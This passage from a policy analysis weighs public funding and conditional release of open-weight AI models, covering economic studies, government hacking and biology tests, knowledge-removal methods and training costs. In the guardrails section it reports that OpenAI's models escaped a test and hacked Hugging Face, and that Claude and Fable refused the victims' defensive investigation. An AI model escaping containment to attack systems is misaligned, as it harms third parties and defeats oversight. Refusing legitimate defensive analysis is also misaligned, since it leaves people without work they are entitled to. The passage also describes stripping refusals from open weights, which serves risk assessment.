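| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 1.4 points (23%) |

The adjustment matters because part of the public project had gone first for genes that scientists already thought medically important. Celera's genes may therefore have been less promising from the start. The last column allows for this by taking account of how many papers had appeared on each gene between 1970 and 2000. (Its percentages are relative to the average for all genes.)

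Williams also followed each gene over time and found that papers about it increased in the first year after it became public and stayed at the higher level. The final comparison used only Celera's genes, of which 1,047 became public in 2002 and 635 in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict its release year, so the two groups should have been equally promising. Yet several years later, scientists still knew less about the genes released in 2003. The results are consistent with each extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year's research.

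Williams puts the overall reduction in later research and products at 20% to 30%. The individual estimates range from about 12% to 45%, depending on the outcome and method, so the overall figure is a reasonable but imprecise summary.

Some of the lost work may have moved to other genes, in which case the total loss to science was smaller. Celera may also have sped up the public project, which moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 after the company appeared. The study therefore shows the harm from Celera's terms once the company had sequenced the genes, but not whether the public would have been better off without Celera. Williams points out that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum to put its genes in the public domain. A government could do the same with a finished AI model, which would avoid paying for failed training runs.

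### Patents, mice and satellite images

Exclusive rights do not always have this effect. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes claimed in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, gene patents had no quantitatively important effect on later innovation.

One possible explanation is that a patent reveals the sequence to everyone, whereas Celera sold access to a database and restricted how people could use it. Williams cites surveys suggesting that scientists change their projects when they can't get data, software or materials. Closed model weights are more like Celera's database than like a patent, because researchers who don't have the weights can't study them, even if the law would allow it.

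Research mice provide another test of how access affects research. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements that made it cheaper for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice to which the chemical company DuPont held rights. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) linked each mouse to the papers that described it, then compared how later research changed for mice that the agreements covered and mice that they didn't. According to Williams, an early version of the study found that citations to papers on the covered mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to the others.

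The agreements also brought in new researchers and led to more varied work, and the published version found no fall in the number of new mice created. This last result addresses the usual worry that openness removes the reason to create anything. However, academic scientists can gain publications and grants from a new mouse even if they can't sell it. An AI company that needs to recover the cost of a training run may respond differently.

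In *The Private Impact of Public Data*, Nagaraj (2022) studied how public images from NASA's Landsat satellites affected gold exploration. Mining companies used the images to look for promising rock formations, but technical failures and cloud cover left some regions without usable images for longer than others. Because these gaps had little to do with where the gold was, Nagaraj could compare discoveries in regions mapped earlier and later. He reports that mapping nearly doubled the rate of significant discoveries and raised new entrants' share of discoveries from about 10% to 25%.

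Established companies seem to have gained too. If a region had ten discoveries, nine by established companies, doubling the total to 20 and giving newcomers a quarter would leave established companies with 15. So public data can help small competitors without making large ones worse off. In an earlier version of the study, the gains were largest in regions with strong local institutions, which suggests that data alone may do little where people lack the means to use it. Because the study compares regions with and without public images, it supports paying for useful data but can't show how much less the images would have achieved if a company had sold them.

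### The return on government research

These studies each cover one field, but Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, estimated the return on US government research as a whole. They examined every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five agencies, including NASA and NIH. They picked out the changes that did not seem to respond to the state of the economy, then tracked business productivity for up to 15 years after each one.

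Government research outside defence raised productivity, mostly after eight years or more. The latest version of the paper puts the return at 140% to 210%, down from 150% to 300% in the first version. To see why the return is so high, suppose a 1% increase in the stock of government research raises output by about 0.11%. The stock is worth about 6% of GDP, so an extra dollar of it raises annual output by about $1.83 (0.11/0.06), a return of 183% a year before subtracting the value that old research loses.

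The estimate depends heavily on the space race, and is much less statistically certain without data from the late 1950s and early 1960s. It is also an average over many kinds of research, some of which achieved nothing, so it may not apply to the next dollar spent on AI.

Congress's budget analysts estimate a lower return. In *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026) calculate that an extra federal dollar for non-defence research adds $3.57 to $3.82 to GDP over 30 years, in today's money. Fieldhouse and Mertens' preferred estimate implies $7.43, though over an unlimited period. Campbell and colleagues use much of the same evidence but average the result with that of a second method, which adds up the effects of paying and training researchers and buying equipment. Fieldhouse and Mertens also think such research pays for itself in the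 long run through higher tax revenue, while Campbell and colleagues find that a borrowed dollar still costs the government 65 cents after 30 years, not counting interest.

Both papers compare more research with less, so neither measures what openness adds. However, Fieldhouse and Mertens could not find a reliable productivity gain from defence research, and they suggest that secrecy limits the spread of military discoveries. But defence funding also goes more towards product development, and its benefits may take more than 15 years to appear. Moretti and colleagues did find gains from defence research when they compared countries. The defence results are therefore weak evidence against a closed national AI programme.

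According to Campbell and colleagues, the effects of public research spending on productivity build up for about 15 years after the money is spent. Model weights will be out of date long before then. Most of any similar return from public AI research will therefore probably have to come from methods, data and trained people, which remain useful when better models arrive.

### How open source software came to be worth $8.8 trillion

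Supporters of open AI often point to the value of open source software. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) estimated this value in two ways in *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software*, using data on the code inside companies' products and on their websites. Rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that used a package had to write its own version, the total cost would be $8.8 trillion, as The Decoder reported.

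The second number is more than 2,000 times the first because it rests on the assumption that companies could neither share code nor buy it from each other. If a package costs $100,000 to write and 1,000 companies use it, this method values it at $100 million. But without the free version, somebody would probably write the package once and sell it. At $5,000 a copy, the companies would pay $5 million in total. Society would lose less than that, because most of the money would go to the seller. The harm would fall mainly on users who could not afford the price or were not allowed to alter the code.

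The $8.8 trillion estimate is also uncertain, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. More than $5 trillion of it comes from code in one programming language, Go, according to heise online's *Harvard study*. The figure is best read as evidence that companies reuse free code on an enormous scale, and a finance ministry shouldn't use it to predict the return on an open model.

The finding that about 3,000 programmers produced 96% of this value suggests that a government could support much of the software companies rely on by paying fairly few people.

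### What customers could save with open models

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives a more direct estimate for AI, using prices and usage from OpenRouter, a service that gives businesses access to many models. Closed models processed 80% of the tokens there, although they cost six times as much as open models on average and performed only slightly better.

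Nagle and Yue looked for cases where customers had chosen a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and scored higher on standard tests. They calculated that moving this usage to the better open models would cut average prices by more than 70%. They then applied this result to the whole market for API access to language models, which they estimated at $35.1 billion in 2025, and got a saving of $24.8 billion.

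Their full range is $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. The low end applies a 57% saving to the $35.1 billion market, and the high end applies an 80% saving to another estimate of the market, $60.4 billion. The result therefore depends on the market's size and on whether OpenRouter's customers, who account for just under 1% of it, are typical. They may not be, since a business that uses a service for comparing models can probably switch more easily than most.

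The estimate also accounts only for price and test scores. Customers may have good reasons to pay more, such as reliability, the cost of rewriting their software, or distrust of a foreign developer. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and describe their result as a measure of how much customers seem to value such factors. If those reasons are sound, much of the $24.8 billion is not a real saving.

Even a real saving for customers is partly a loss for closed developers. If a customer moves from a $6 closed model to a $1 open one, and both cost $1 to run, the customer gains $5 and the closed developer loses $5. Society gains only if the lower price leads people to use AI in ways they would not have paid for at the old price. But Nagle and Yue leave out research and specialised models that build on open weights, which they think could be worth even more than the savings.

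Open models had already saved their users much less than the potential saving. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching to closed models would have cost these users between $350 million and $1.23 billion, at most about a twentieth of that potential. Customers were ignoring good open models, so paying to train another might have changed little. Independent testing or help with switching might have done more.

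Usage has since shifted toward open-weight models, at least on OpenRouter. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports that they had 69.1% of the tokens in a later snapshot. Customers may therefore already be getting some of the savings, although token share is a poor measure of how much money they have saved.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to estimate what developers gain and lose by being more open. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so developers who open their models must expect most of their gains to come later. This fits the argument that private companies supply too little openness, but it also means that a subsidy might need to cover only part of the cost.

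### AlphaFold's changing terms

AlphaFold, a series of AI systems that predict the shapes of proteins, shows how public and private research can depend on each other. Google DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, an open archive that scientists, many of them publicly funded, had been filling since 1971. Working out one protein's structure in a laboratory could take months or years, and a company would have had little reason to build such a collection and give it away.

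In 2021 DeepMind published the method and code for AlphaFold 2 and released the weights for non-commercial use, a restriction it lifted in 2022. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, a publicly funded research centre, it also built a free database that grew to more than 200 million predicted structures. Biologists could use it to look up a protein's predicted structure without running the model.

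AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with DNA and potential drugs, came out in May 2024 on stricter terms. DeepMind published a paper without the code and offered a website with a daily limit on predictions and a ban on commercial use. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. In November DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and began giving the weights to academics who applied for them. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, could meanwhile use the system to develop drugs.

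Other groups could soon build similar systems because the training data was still public. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built one of these, Boltz-1, and released it for academic and commercial use. As with Celera, an open alternative limited how long one company could control access, but researchers had to spend time and computing power repeating earlier work.

The archive's terms did not require DeepMind to release anything. A rule that anyone who trained on the data must publish their model might have kept AlphaFold 3 open, or it might have discouraged DeepMind from building AlphaFold at all. Nobody can tell which from this case alone. The case does show that paying for open data can benefit the public even when a private company trains the model, but that the public can't rely on the company to keep its terms the same.

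### How far the findings apply to AI

The genome and mouse studies suggest that easier access leads to more research, by a wider range of people. This probably also holds for AI research that needs a model's weights, but it is less clear for ordinary applications. A company that wanted to use Celera's genes in a product had to negotiate a licence, whereas a start-up can usually build on a closed AI model by signing up and paying the listed price.

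Restrictions on AI may also matter for less time than Celera's, which lasted up to two years. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the closed ones. If delay had the same effect as in Williams's study, waiting three months for an equally good open model would mean losing about three months of later research. This assumes that open developers keep up, which may depend on someone paying them.

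Open models also cost more to use than published gene sequences, because running a model takes more computing. Free access to a model will therefore usually help poorer users less than free access to data of the same value.

The most important difference between an AI agent and a gene sequence is that the agent can act. It can write and run code, send messages and carry out a plan with little human help, so releasing it may create dangers that releasing a gene database doesn't. Genetic data can also contribute to harm, but someone still has to do the laboratory work.

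None of the estimates of the benefits of openness subtracts the expected cost of a rare disaster. Suppose releasing a very capable model brings benefits of $24.8 billion a year, the whole of Nagle and Yue's potential saving, but adds a small yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. An added chance of about 0.25% a year would cancel the benefit. If the benefit were only $1.23 billion, about 0.012% would be enough. Past returns can't show whether the real risk is above or below these levels, because they don't reflect disasters that haven't happened.

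## Misuse risk and whether release should depend on safety tests

By testing a model before release, the government that pays for it can learn something about how dangerous releasing it would be. Testing matters more for open weights than for a closed service, because nobody can recall open weights if they prove dangerous.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block them, ban users and repair a safeguard once someone finds a way around it. It can also switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

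The developer of an open-weight model gives up these options on the day of release. Copies spread to private machines where the developer cannot see what people do with them, and anyone with the weights can remove the model's habit of refusing harmful requests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore describes the release of a model with dangerous capabilities as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

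Some users want the permanence of open weights. A hospital that builds a service on them knows that the developer can't change or withdraw them. AISI's own safety researchers also need weights for some of their work. Closed weights are not completely safe either, since a thief who copies them gets everything a download would have provided.

### Marginal risk

The danger of releasing a model also depends on what people can already do without it. The extra harm caused by the release is called the marginal risk. Suppose 100 criminals try to break into small companies' networks, and 10 succeed with existing tools but 25 would succeed with a new model. Releasing the model would then add 15 break-ins. If an equally capable model were already free to download, the 25 break-ins would happen anyway and the release would add none.

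A closed model of the same ability affects this comparison only to the extent that criminals can use it. If its safeguards limit criminals to 12 break-ins, an open release still adds 13. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found the strongest guardrails in a handful of very capable closed models, but argues in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that these guardrails offer little practical security if capable open-weight models answer the same questions.

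The benefit of a release, like its risk, depends on the alternatives. If an equally capable model is already freely available, another one adds little harm but also little value, so low marginal risk alone does not justify spending public money. The new model would also need some advantage, such as published training data or better performance in a neglected language, and most advantages of that kind add little danger.

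### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 the launch of Kimi K3 led some US officials to consider restricting Chinese open models. Twenty-five companies and other organisations responded on 24 July with the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Nvidia published. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights and altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and rehearse their response. They also think that many independent teams will find more flaws in an open model, and build better safeguards for it, than one company's staff could. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and oppose premature restrictions.

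Dario Amodei replied three days later on the website of Anthropic, which had not signed. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

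Amodei doubts that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. A sufficiently capable model might let someone weaponize a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. Software is easier to defend because a company can send a fix to millions of machines within days of learning about a flaw, though some customers will be slow to install it.

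The two sides agree about most existing open models. They differ mainly on whether evidence of danger should come before or after a release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for risks like fraud, where many small losses would reveal the problem before the total grew very large. It works badly for a pandemic, because the first demonstrated harm could be the disaster, and nobody could withdraw the model afterwards.

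Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Dell sells servers, and Meta, Mistral, Arcee and Reflection develop open models. Andreessen Horowitz and Emergence Capital, which also signed, invest in start-ups. Anthropic sells access to closed models and can't charge as much for it when good open models are cheap. Critics including David Sacks accused the company of citing safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been the goal.

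Mandatory tests could also favour large laboratories, as Sacks objected when Amodei later proposed a plan to slow AI development. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports exempting less capable models, provided that AI companies do not set the threshold alone. Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's main closed-model rivals, added their names to the letter within days, so what a company sells doesn't necessarily determine its position.

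### When guardrails hinder defenders

The best example for the letter's side is Hugging Face's response after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the company. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Its staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable for help investigating, but the models refused much of the work because their guardrails treated analysing an attack like launching one. The staff then made progress with a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

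Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses this case to argue that closed models' guardrails can create security problems of their own. Mishcon de Reya adds that OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test, so the victim faced tighter restrictions than the attacker.

This is only one case, but it is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no supplier can restrict. It is weaker evidence for releasing frontier models, because GLM-5.2 was useful despite being well behind the best closed models at hacking. Mishcon de Reya would prefer closed developers to give vetted professionals a less restricted version and hold them accountable for its use. That could work for a security company that applies in advance, but a small hospital in the middle of an attack has no time to apply. A public agency might keep a capable open model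 running for such emergencies.

### What government tests have found about hacking

AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so AISI concluded the gap had narrowed.

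The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with a closed model from February 2026 in hacking and with one from December 2025 in overall ability. An AISI report on wider trends gives a general gap of four to eight months between open and closed models, based on its reading of external data. Raschka later put the gap at about three months, using a different index and a newer open model. Funders should care most about the gap in dangerous skills, which can differ from the gap in general ability.

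AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. A lag of four to seven months would have open models matching those two between August and November. AISI warned that it could not predict this from its results, and Kimi K3, an open model released in July, was still well short of both.

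The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together. In one benchmark, models had to write programs that exploit 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, Kimi K3 averaged 17, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it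 to and gives it access to the network. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

A success rate of one in ten is less reassuring when attempts are cheap. At the developers' listed prices, one attempt at such a simulated attack cost about $85 with the older closed models in AISI's comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make ten attempts with GLM-5.2 for about $460.

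The open models' safeguards did little to stop the testers. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused ten exploit tasks that CAISI presented without a malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent such work either. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place, so someone with an altered copy could get at least as much from the model as CAISI did.

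### Thinner evidence on biology

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct, so a model that gives wrong instructions would look unsafe on this test even if it were of little use to a terrorist.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, tested AI models on biological tasks. GLM-5.1 was the most successful of the three open-weight models, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026). Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, so the results cannot be used to measure how far the open models trail them.

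AISI reports that the best models now outperform experts with PhDs on open-ended chemistry and biology questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. Open models caught up in hacking within months and may do the same here, but AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other fields. Even with good written advice, a beginner may also be unable to do the laboratory work. The evidence on biology is therefore too weak to show that current open models are dangerous or that the next ones will be safe. This uncertainty supports Amodei's request for tests more than it supports a ban.

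### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

People who have a model's weights can remove its refusals fairly easily, but they will find it harder to add knowledge the model never learned. Researchers from Oxford, the non-profit EleutherAI and AISI tested this by removing text about biological threats from the training data. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted extensive further training on the missing material, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. Stephen Casper of AISI, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford that filtering could help developers balance safety and innovation in open-source AI. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user gave them, so filtering does less to stop people who already have the right documents.

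Filtering produces a single model that lacks the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to avoid this with a method called GRAM, which confines each sensitive subject to a removable part of the model:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra artificial neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject.
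2. When the model trains on ordinary text, it learns in much the usual way.
3. When it trains on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but most or all of the learning takes place in the virology module.
4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module or leave it in for users who need it.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting a module removed the knowledge nearly as well as never training on the subject, and general performance stayed close to normal. The knowledge was also hard to restore with malicious training data. By contrast, a method for erasing knowledge from a finished model only suppressed it, and further training brought most of it back.

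GRAM would suit a public laboratory that serves different kinds of users. Each of the four modules can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions. The laboratory could publish the weights without the virology module and keep the full version for vetted researchers. With data filtering, it would have to train a second model to do this.

Nobody has shown that this works on frontier models. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is 560 times that size. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that the tests measured how well models predict text, not what they can do in practice, and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Hacking is probably one of them, because it draws heavily on ordinary programming skill.

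Roland and colleagues also found that larger models remained better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, even though removal undid more of their training. A large model without its virology module could therefore be more dangerous than a small model with one, so the developer would have to test the reduced version before releasing it.

### The gap in the US testing framework

The US government has a framework for testing advanced models before release, but it was written for closed models. The framework implements the voluntary scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026, and agencies had 60 days to develop the tests, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the tests may build on CAISI's existing work. CAISI already had some access to closed models, and in May the government signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft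 and xAI, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.

On 4 August officials showed companies the finished framework. It defined a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). It also included a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*). Open-weight models were therefore exempt from the framework's voluntary testing.

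The exemption may not have lasted. At the same meeting, officials told companies that they might extend the framework to open models, Mitchell reported. On 13 August PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. No public confirmation had followed by early December, so on the public evidence the exemption still stands. But the framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the government could have changed the rule without announcing it.

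A newer agreement covers some developers of open models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They also do not cover a model that a university trains with a federal grant.

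### Conditional release as a funding rule

A funding agency can make release depend on safety tests without waiting for the White House. Each grant can require the developer to release the model by default if it tests below a danger threshold, and to delay or restrict release if it tests above. This would be easier to introduce than Amodei's mandatory tests, which would need legislation and, as he says, international participation to be effective.

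Most publicly funded models would not need a full test. Suppose a model would be worth $10 million a month to the public, and testing delays its release by three months, which costs $30 million. If there is a 2% chance that the release would cause $5 billion of harm, and the test catches half of such cases, testing prevents $50 million of harm on average, more than the delay costs. At a 0.1% chance, it prevents only $2.5 million, far less than the delay costs. An agency could therefore exempt models that are small or clearly weaker than existing open ones, including Apertus and Ai2's models.

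The agency that paid for a model will want a successful launch, so a separate body should run the tests and decide whether the model has passed. AISI and CAISI are the obvious candidates because they already test open-weight models and have published results that outsiders can criticise. A threshold based only on classified tests would be harder to challenge, and researchers would not know what standard they had to meet.

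Testing can be quick. The institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 one week after its launch and four days before the deadline for releasing its weights. But they used only one exploit benchmark and one simulated network, and a proper decision about release would require more tests, especially in biology. The grant should set a time limit, perhaps 60 days, after which the developer may release the weights unless the tester gives written reasons for more delay. Otherwise cautious officials could keep models closed by never finishing the tests.

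Anyone testing whether a model is safe to release openly should assume that someone will remove its refusals and train it further. OpenAI tested for this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other open-weight models. The altered versions were weaker overall than o3, which was below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. In biology, they were at most slightly better than existing open models.

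Marginal risk cannot be the only standard. If each new model may be up to 5 points more dangerous than the best open one on a 100-point scale, four developers releasing models in turn could raise the danger by 20 points while each passed the test. A fixed limit would prevent this. Models below the limit could be released whatever else was available, while a model above it could be released only if it added nothing to the dangerous abilities that people could already download.

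Kimi K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so it would pass only if the agency set the limit high enough to release a model that can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network. The limit should also leave a margin for the model to become more capable after release, because people will build better tools around the weights and the developer will be unable to respond.

**What happens to a project that fails.** Failure need not waste the public's money, since the team can still publish much of its work.

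| Test result | What the public gets | What the project does next |
|---|---|---|
| Below the fixed limit | Weights, code and data at once | Continues as planned |
| Above the limit, but no more dangerous than existing open models | Weights, if they offer something the existing models lack | Records the comparison, so that others can check it |
| Above the limit in hacking, and stronger than existing open models | Research papers and a weaker model now, perhaps the weights later | Uses the model to find and report software flaws, then takes the test again |
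| Above the limit in biology, and stronger than existing open models | A version without the dangerous knowledge, if that version passes | Keeps the full model under guard and gives vetted researchers access |

Hacking and biology need different treatment because a six-month delay in release gives companies time to repair software but does much less to prepare a country for a new disease. The project would need money to protect the weights it withheld, which many universities are not equipped to do. The grant should pay the team for submitting the model to the test, whatever the result, because researchers would have a reason to hide what their model could do if payment depended on passing.

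Such a rule would cover only publicly funded models. If a private company or a foreign laboratory released an equally dangerous model the following month, the agency would have gained one month of protection by withholding its own. That month could still be useful if defenders were warned and used the time, but it would do little about biological risks that take years to reduce.

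## Can public budgets pay for competitive open models?

Rules for releasing dangerous models matter only if publicly funded developers can build models capable enough to be dangerous. So far, their general-purpose models have trailed the best company models, usually by a wide margin. Whether a government could afford to close the gap depends on whether it must pay only for a training run or also for the laboratory that prepares it, which costs far more.

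### The price of one training run

Initial training of the larger version of Switzerland's Apertus would cost about $9 million at an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour. The model has 70 billion parameters and was first trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per token for every parameter the model uses at a time, according to a common rule of thumb, so the run needed roughly 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run would take about 4.4 million chip-hours.

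The table applies the same method to other models. BLOOM was a French-backed model, Olmo 3 comes from Ai2, and Marin is an open project that began at Stanford in 2024. Details of Marin's largest run come from Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The last row uses the size implied by Berg and Ho's estimates for a national AGI project.

| Model | Parameters used at a time | Tokens | Operations | Illustrative cost of the run |
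|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | $0.5 million |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $9 million |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| Marin 535B (2026) | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $3.4 million |
| Largest model of mid-2025 | – | – | About 4 × 10²⁶ | $560 million |

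Real runs cost more than this, because chips fail and older ones are slower. BLOOM's computing time was worth about €3 million in 2022. Even so, a small country can easily pay for a run like Apertus's. A run as big as the largest of mid-2025 would cost about 60 times as much, but only a ninth of the sum announced for the Genesis Mission. The largest runs have probably grown since then, though companies rarely publish what these runs cost.

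The table also shows why total parameter counts are a poor guide to cost. Marin's model has 535 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as Apertus, but it needs less than half as much computation because it uses only 23 billion parameters at a time.

### The price of a laboratory

The final training run of DeepSeek V3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, cost about $5 million, which many people in early 2025 took to be the full cost of such a model. Lambert calls the figure misleading in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the August 2025 essay that launched the ATOM Project. A developer also needs chips for experiments to work out how to train the model, and usually a team of fifty to a few hundred people. This is why the project asks for several clusters of at least 10,000 leading chips each.

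Lambert told the Washington Post that access to 10,000 such chips would cost at least $100 million, according to Slashdot's *Initiative Seeks AI Lab to Build 'American Truly Open Models' (ATOM)*. That is $10,000 per chip, or only $1.14 an hour if it covers a full year, so it is best read as a minimum. At $2 an hour, the chips would cost $175 million a year. If the laboratory also employed 200 people at an average cost of $400,000, its annual budget would be $255 million, and a final training run like Apertus's would take less than 4% of it.

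Serving a model to users costs extra. If 10 million people each used 20,000 tokens a day, and each million tokens cost $1 to process, the bill would be $73 million a year. Unlike the cost of training, this bill would rise as more people used the model.

The laboratory would have to keep releasing new models too. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that developers on Hugging Face use a model intensely when it first appears, then quickly move to newer ones. A government that pays for only one release would probably lose many of the model's users.

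Private spending is much larger. Fortune reported that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing in November 2026. The company's revenue and operating loss for the third quarter imply operating costs of about $190 million a day, so it spends the imagined laboratory's annual budget in about 32 hours. This comparison overstates the gap in research, because much of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers and the commitments extend over years. Even so, the gap is too large for a public programme to try to match a leading company in every area.

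The size of a competitive open model also changes quickly. In August 2025 Lambert thought that a leading open model needed 200 billion to 600 billion parameters or somewhat more. Within a year Moonshot had released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. A government that took two years to approve a budget and build a cluster could end up with equipment suited to a model that was no longer competitive.

### BLOOM's bad timing

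BLOOM was the first big attempt to build a large language model in the open with public help. Linåker and colleagues recount that Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries, and that the French government subsidised their time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The model had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages. Anyone could download it, but its licence banned certain harmful uses, so it would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

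When BLOOM came out in July 2022, its developers found it about as accurate in English as the original GPT-3, then two years old, and worse than several newer models. Lambert blames underfunding for the limits of projects like BLOOM, but BLOOM's final training run used slightly more computation than GPT-3's. A shortage of computing time for that run therefore does not explain why BLOOM did no better than GPT-3.

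BLOOM suffered partly from bad timing. Its training started in March 2022, the same month DeepMind researchers showed that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. They recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, and BLOOM had about two. By that rule, the same amount of computation could have trained a model with 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, which would probably have been better and certainly cheaper to run. A laboratory with money for a second training run could have applied the finding within months.

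### Apertus after a year

The first version of Apertus appeared in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On general tests of language understanding, the larger one roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which was then more than a year old.

Apertus 1.5 accepts input other than text, reasons through problems and handles longer documents. In the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, its developers describe Apertus as competitive with the top open models of the same size. That comparison excludes much larger models such as Kimi K3, which came out in the same month as Apertus 1.5 and has 40 times as many parameters as the larger Apertus model.

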